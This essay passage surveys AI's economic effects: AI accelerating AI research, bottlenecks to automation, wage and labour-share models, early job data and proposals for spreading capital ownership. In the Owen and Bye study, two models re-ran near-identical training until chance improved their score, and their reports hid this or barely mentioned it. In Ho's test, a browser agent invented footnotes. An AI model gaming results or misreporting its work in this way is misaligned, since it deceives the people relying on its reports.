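One published reply accepts much of this but argues that AI research is an unusual job. Its workers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is profitable even if AI is expensive to run. Researchers can try many bad ideas and keep the best one, so a mistake does less harm than it would in surgery. AI companies also know the work well, hold detailed records of it and face little regulation. The reply adds that research on chips and weapons could matter more for national power than for GDP, so governments may pursue it even if other uses of AI are more profitable.

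Events in 2026 have partly supported the reply. In November METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. So AI is speeding up its own development well before it has taken over most ordinary work.

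However, AI can't yet do the whole job of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. The goal was to match the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved about 35% of that improvement, but its method made training slower. Adjusted for time, the figure was 15%, and most of the method seemed to copy earlier work. Fable achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports hid this or barely mentioned it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't match its result. The test covers only one paper, but it suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as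 having them.

AI could double the speed of research despite this failure. If AI makes half of the steps in research a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes about twice as fast. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that even a hundredfold gain on some steps may speed up the whole only a little. A tenfold speedup would require AI to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work, including tasks that standard tests leave out. A June 2026 essay by Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once with no clear measure of success.

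Even full automation might not remove every limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts production with research. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one useful paper. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different parts and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need to test one change before making the next.

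In Trammell's model, either the supply of researchers and equipment or the ability to divide work among them limits the pace of research, whichever is scarcer. He calls this ability "parallelization technology", and one example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, economic growth explodes as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves even more slowly, automated research could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

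Trammell thinks an explosion of technology is the more likely result, and he lists advantages that AI researchers would have over human ones. They could share complete records of their work and start new projects without years of training. No one has measured how quickly their ability to work together improves. He suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents and recording when the extra ones begin to duplicate each other's work. His argument gives some support to Erdil and Barnett because it applies to research but not to ordinary production, which an economy can always expand by adding another warehouse with the same robots.

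### Getting AI into everyday work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho tried to get AI to do parts of his own work. He asked the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild GATE's website. The page worked, but many of its results differed greatly from the real model's. Another Claude model wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. He then asked ChatGPT's browser agent to do the tedious job of moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. It copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

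That last failure shows why reliability matters so much for adoption. A person who has to watch every step saves little time, and one mistake can do more harm than the work was worth. Ho noted that the tasks AI can complete were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for the software work METR tracks. But both lengths were doubling about twice a year, so computer use would be roughly three years behind. In February 2026 he gave even odds that AI would manage the website by late 2027, the transfer by mid-2028 and the article by around the start of 2029.

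Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI on regular staff tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the points. This is a high score for models on real work, but it doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks, and someone still has to find and fix what is missing.

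Ho doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three of his tasks. If AI writes better podcast questions than he does, he can spend more time on follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks such shifts can continue for a surprisingly long time, because people often discover a bottleneck only when they reach it. Forecasts that reduce a job to one skill will therefore tend to be too early.

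Firms have nevertheless begun to change how they divide work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, in which one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. This figure counts people, so a worker who hands over one small task counts as much as one who hands over most of a job.

The supply of AI workers may soon grow faster than firms can use them. Epoch estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. With cheaper models the number could reach nearly two billion, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Jason Li and Lynette Bye raised the obvious question in the title of an October essay for Epoch AI, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming. Is there work for them?*

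The United States has a little over 160 million workers, so the 34% of its work that can be done remotely corresponds to about 55 million people. If 171 million agents did this work at a person's pace but around the clock, they would increase remote labour about 13-fold. By Barnett's formula, output would then be 1.8 times today's level if σ is 0.5, and five times if σ is 10, assuming half the displaced workers move to other jobs. These figures also assume that AI can already do all remote work and that firms have reorganised to use it. The agents can't do the in-person tasks, two-thirds of the total by Barnett's count, until much better robots are available.

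In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. If the chip company Nvidia's revenue had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached that figure in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow instead, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

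He also calculated how much hardware AI workers would need, assuming that each would at first use at least as much computation as a human brain. In 20 years, $10 trillion of annual spending could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, if chip prices kept falling at the same rate. An important assumption in his forecast was that neither the economy nor AI algorithms would advance much faster until AI had already automated much of the economy. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against that assumption, and so a reason to think that 20 years is too long.

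## Wages, the labour share and who owns the capital

Higher output does not guarantee higher pay. In January 2025, Barnett argued that AGI could push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. He starts from the usual production function of technology, labour and capital, and adds an input W:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

W stands for land and other inputs that investment can't increase. GATE leaves W out by default. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals a worker's marginal product, the extra output from one more worker. In this equation, that is a × Y/L.

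Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI increases the supply of labour 100-fold. If capital doesn't grow, wages fall to 100^(−0.4), or about 16% of their old level, because 100 times as many workers share the same factories and roads. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages fall to 63%, because only land hasn't grown, and technology would have to improve about 1.6-fold to keep wages at their old level. In both cases labour as a whole still earns 60% of income, but humans are only 1% of the workforce and earn 0.6%.

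Barnett thinks capital such as railways could at first grow more slowly than computing power. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would require extensive planning and slow permitting. But AI could also speed up construction and research, so he finds it plausible that wages will keep rising for many years after AGI arrives. In this first phase, technology improves faster than land becomes scarce.

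The second phase begins when technology nears its physical limits. Productivity growth of even 1% a year can't continue forever, because after 30,000 years it would have multiplied productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once growth in technology stops, each additional AI worker makes land scarcer and lowers wages. Population growth had the same effect before the Industrial Revolution, but wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the survivors could demand more. AI workers would remove that floor, since they can keep multiplying as long as wages cover the cost of running them. They could also make food more expensive by competing with farms for land.

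Barnett gives a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. These figures allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to hire people, and reluctance to let AI manage organisations. The equation supports a slow decline better than a crash by 2045. With the exponents above and no progress in technology, labour and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold before scarce land cut wages by 90%. An early crash would require capital to lag far behind labour, or land to be much harder to replace than the equation assumes.

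### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or check 100 invoices in an hour, while a person can write one report or check ten invoices. In the time it takes to check an invoice, the AI could write a whole report, but the person could write only a tenth of one. Total output is therefore highest if the person checks invoices.

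However, an employer will pay the person no more than it would cost to have the AI do the same ten invoices, which takes six minutes. If the AI costs $1 an hour, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. If the AI's time is valuable enough to cost $500 an hour, the person could earn up to $50. Barnett is therefore right that comparative advantage guarantees useful work but not a living wage.

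His forecast covers wages, not people's overall welfare. He is broadly optimistic that people will live comfortably on investments, government payments or charity, though he doesn't rule out their losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

### When full automation would raise wages

One critic asks why Barnett counts AI as labour rather than capital, since more capital normally raises wages. Power looms replaced weavers and trains replaced wagon drivers, yet wages rose throughout the industrial age. The critic expects people to move up to managing teams of AI agents, and later to owning the businesses that AI runs. The critic also finds it absurd to worry about wages in a society that has reached the limits of physics, because such a society could easily meet everyone's needs. One reader replies that a person with no property and no valuable labour would still depend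 on other people's generosity.

Whether AI counts as labour or capital matters less than whether people still add something to production that AI can't fully replace. Trammell worked out how this affects wages once AI and robots can make everything by themselves, at a lower cost than human labour. The answer also depends on returns to scale:

| Returns to scale on labour and capital | People still add something AI can't fully replace | AI replaces people perfectly |
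|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

One of his examples of constant returns is, in simplified form, Y = (√K + √L)². If capital and labour both equal 1, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so workers receive half of all income. If capital grows to 100 and labour stays at 1, output is 121 and the wage is 11. Workers earn 5.5 times as much as before, although their share of income has fallen to 9%.

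If AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and returns to scale are constant, adding robots is like adding people, and wages need not change as long as the supply of equipment keeps pace. Trammell thinks non-economists often miss this when they ask why anyone would hire a person if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could do that much work, it would be worth far more than it is today.

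Trammell warns that economists often make the opposite mistake, because wages can fall even when the table shows them rising. If machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools that make people productive, investors will stop buying the tools. For this reason, he even suggested that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett. He considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now, since natural resources earn a small share of income. Barnett replied that Trammell's conditions for falling wages are nearly the same as his own, and that he finds them plausible in the long run. They agree on the theory, but which row and column of the table will describe the future economy remains a matter of judgment.

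### Wages can fall before automation is complete

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. As AI takes over more tasks, the economy has to spread its capital more thinly, while workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Human labour earns more than capital only until the amount of labour on each human task matches the amount of capital on each automated one. This happens when AI can do half of all tasks if capital and labour are in equal supply, and about 91% if there is ten times as much capital as labour. Wages start to fall before that point. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and σ at 0.2, they rise until AI can do a little over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

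Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over twenty years and find that wages rise slightly, then collapse before it is complete, while output growth climbs to 18% a year. If automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many difficult tasks to people. In that case, wages collapse at first but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

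With the settings used in these simulations, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level, which in a rich country is still far above subsistence. Trammell objects that theory gives no guidance on where wages would settle, so the exact level means little. But Korinek and Suh also partly support Barnett's long-run argument. When they add a fixed input that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its traditional pace. They find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

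### Restrepo's more hopeful result

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council, expects humans' share of income to approach zero while their average wage stays at or above its level before AGI. In the simplest version of the model in Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to do all the work that people do. Each person earns the value of the computing power they save. If H is 1 and Q grows from 9 to 999, the human share of income falls from 10% to 0.1%, but wages stay the same.

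To show that wages can't fall below their old level on average, Restrepo imagines that a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. To keep them from leaving, everyone else must pay them at least that much. Some workers could still lose a lot, because their pay drops at once if AI suddenly learns the last task that only they could do.

Two assumptions separate this result from Barnett's. Restrepo's model has no land, so the workers in the zone never have to compete with data centres for it. It also has no factories or railways that might grow more slowly than the AI workforce. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if output depends on other limited resources, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise.

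In the example with 100 times as much labour and capital, wages fall by 37% but rents on land rise 63-fold, so the two together grow almost tenfold. A worker who owns no land, however, just earns 37% less.

Benzell and Fradkin discuss the paper in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*. Benzell objects that a very powerful AI might use up the resources people need for their own work. He still sees about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today, hoping that some essential work will remain that only humans can do. He expects workers' share of income to fall from about 60% to roughly 5–20%, but doubts that it will drop below 1% within a century, partly because some payments require a human by definition, such as the five silver coins that Jewish parents traditionally give a priest after the birth of a first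 son.

### Scenarios for 2030

These models mostly describe a distant end point. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, instead cover the US economy up to 2030, with AI that does office and other cognitive work but no rapid progress in robots. The paper comes from Anthropic's research institute. It gives three scenarios, without probabilities:

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
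|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

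Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only half the rate that counts as explosive. Electricians and builders do well because AI makes the rest of the economy more productive without replacing them. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would compensate cognitive workers for their losses, but they know of no precedent for a transfer of that size in response to new technology.

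The wage figures depend heavily on how readily investment responds to higher returns. In the extreme scenario, a weak response leaves the average wage 9% lower than without AI, although GDP is 21% higher. If capital can expand without limit at its usual rate of return, the average wage is 30% higher. Wages can therefore fall long before AI can do everything if automation outpaces investment.

Unemployment depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages could fall freely, hardly any more cognitive workers would be out of work in the extreme scenario, but cognitive workers' pay would be 42% lower than without AI.

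### Early evidence from young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied US payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of economy-wide job losses on a large scale. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025.

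The cause is in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original finding, although the study had tried to control for other economic shocks. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The timing doesn't settle the cause, because ChatGPT came out and interest rates rose sharply in the same year. The 19% figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs.

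Evidence from France is similarly mixed. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, sees an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers but says existing studies can't determine AI's total effect on jobs. It also warns that some companies blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. Genre and Parpais report that the roughly 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

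The data are consistent with firms first hiring fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff. If that continues, the first people to lose wages will be those who have had the least time to save and invest. The data don't test Barnett's forecast or Restrepo's, since both concern AI that can do all work.

### Spreading ownership

Once most income comes from capital, people's living standards will depend mainly on what they own and what others give them. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each gives ordinary people over capital.

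Charity from the owners of robots gives citizens no influence over companies, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A universal basic income pays everyone cash, but citizens can influence companies only by voting for the governments that tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can pay the dividends to citizens, as Alaska's fund does. The state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens directly, perhaps with limits on selling them.

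The most extreme option would also give each citizen some actual equipment, with a switch to redirect it or turn it off. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly. They include it because it would work like a strike. Workers can stop production today by withholding their labour, and citizens could use the switches to stop it when robots do all the work.

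The ranking is approximate, because a large public fund that votes actively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders would. It also leaves little room for universal basic services, under which the government would provide free necessities such as food and housing.

The case for giving people control rests on the worry that governments may eventually stop supporting people if nobody needs their labour. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because the rich needed educated workers, who could organise and strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already pays for many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because today's taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, whereas the owners of robots may never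 expect to need a basic income.

Governments could also hand out cash and let people choose whether to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give several reasons why this might not be enough. Many people might save too little, because they are used to always being able to earn a living. Each person's shares may also help protect everyone else from a few very powerful owners, a benefit that buyers would ignore. And a public fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, particularly in private companies that accept only large investors.

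Their essay sets aside how governments would raise the money and how much they would raise. Trammell has suggested elsewhere that redistribution could become easier after full automation, because high taxes can discourage productive people from working but have no such effect on robots. But taxes could still discourage people from building the robots, which would slow the growth that would pay for the transfers.
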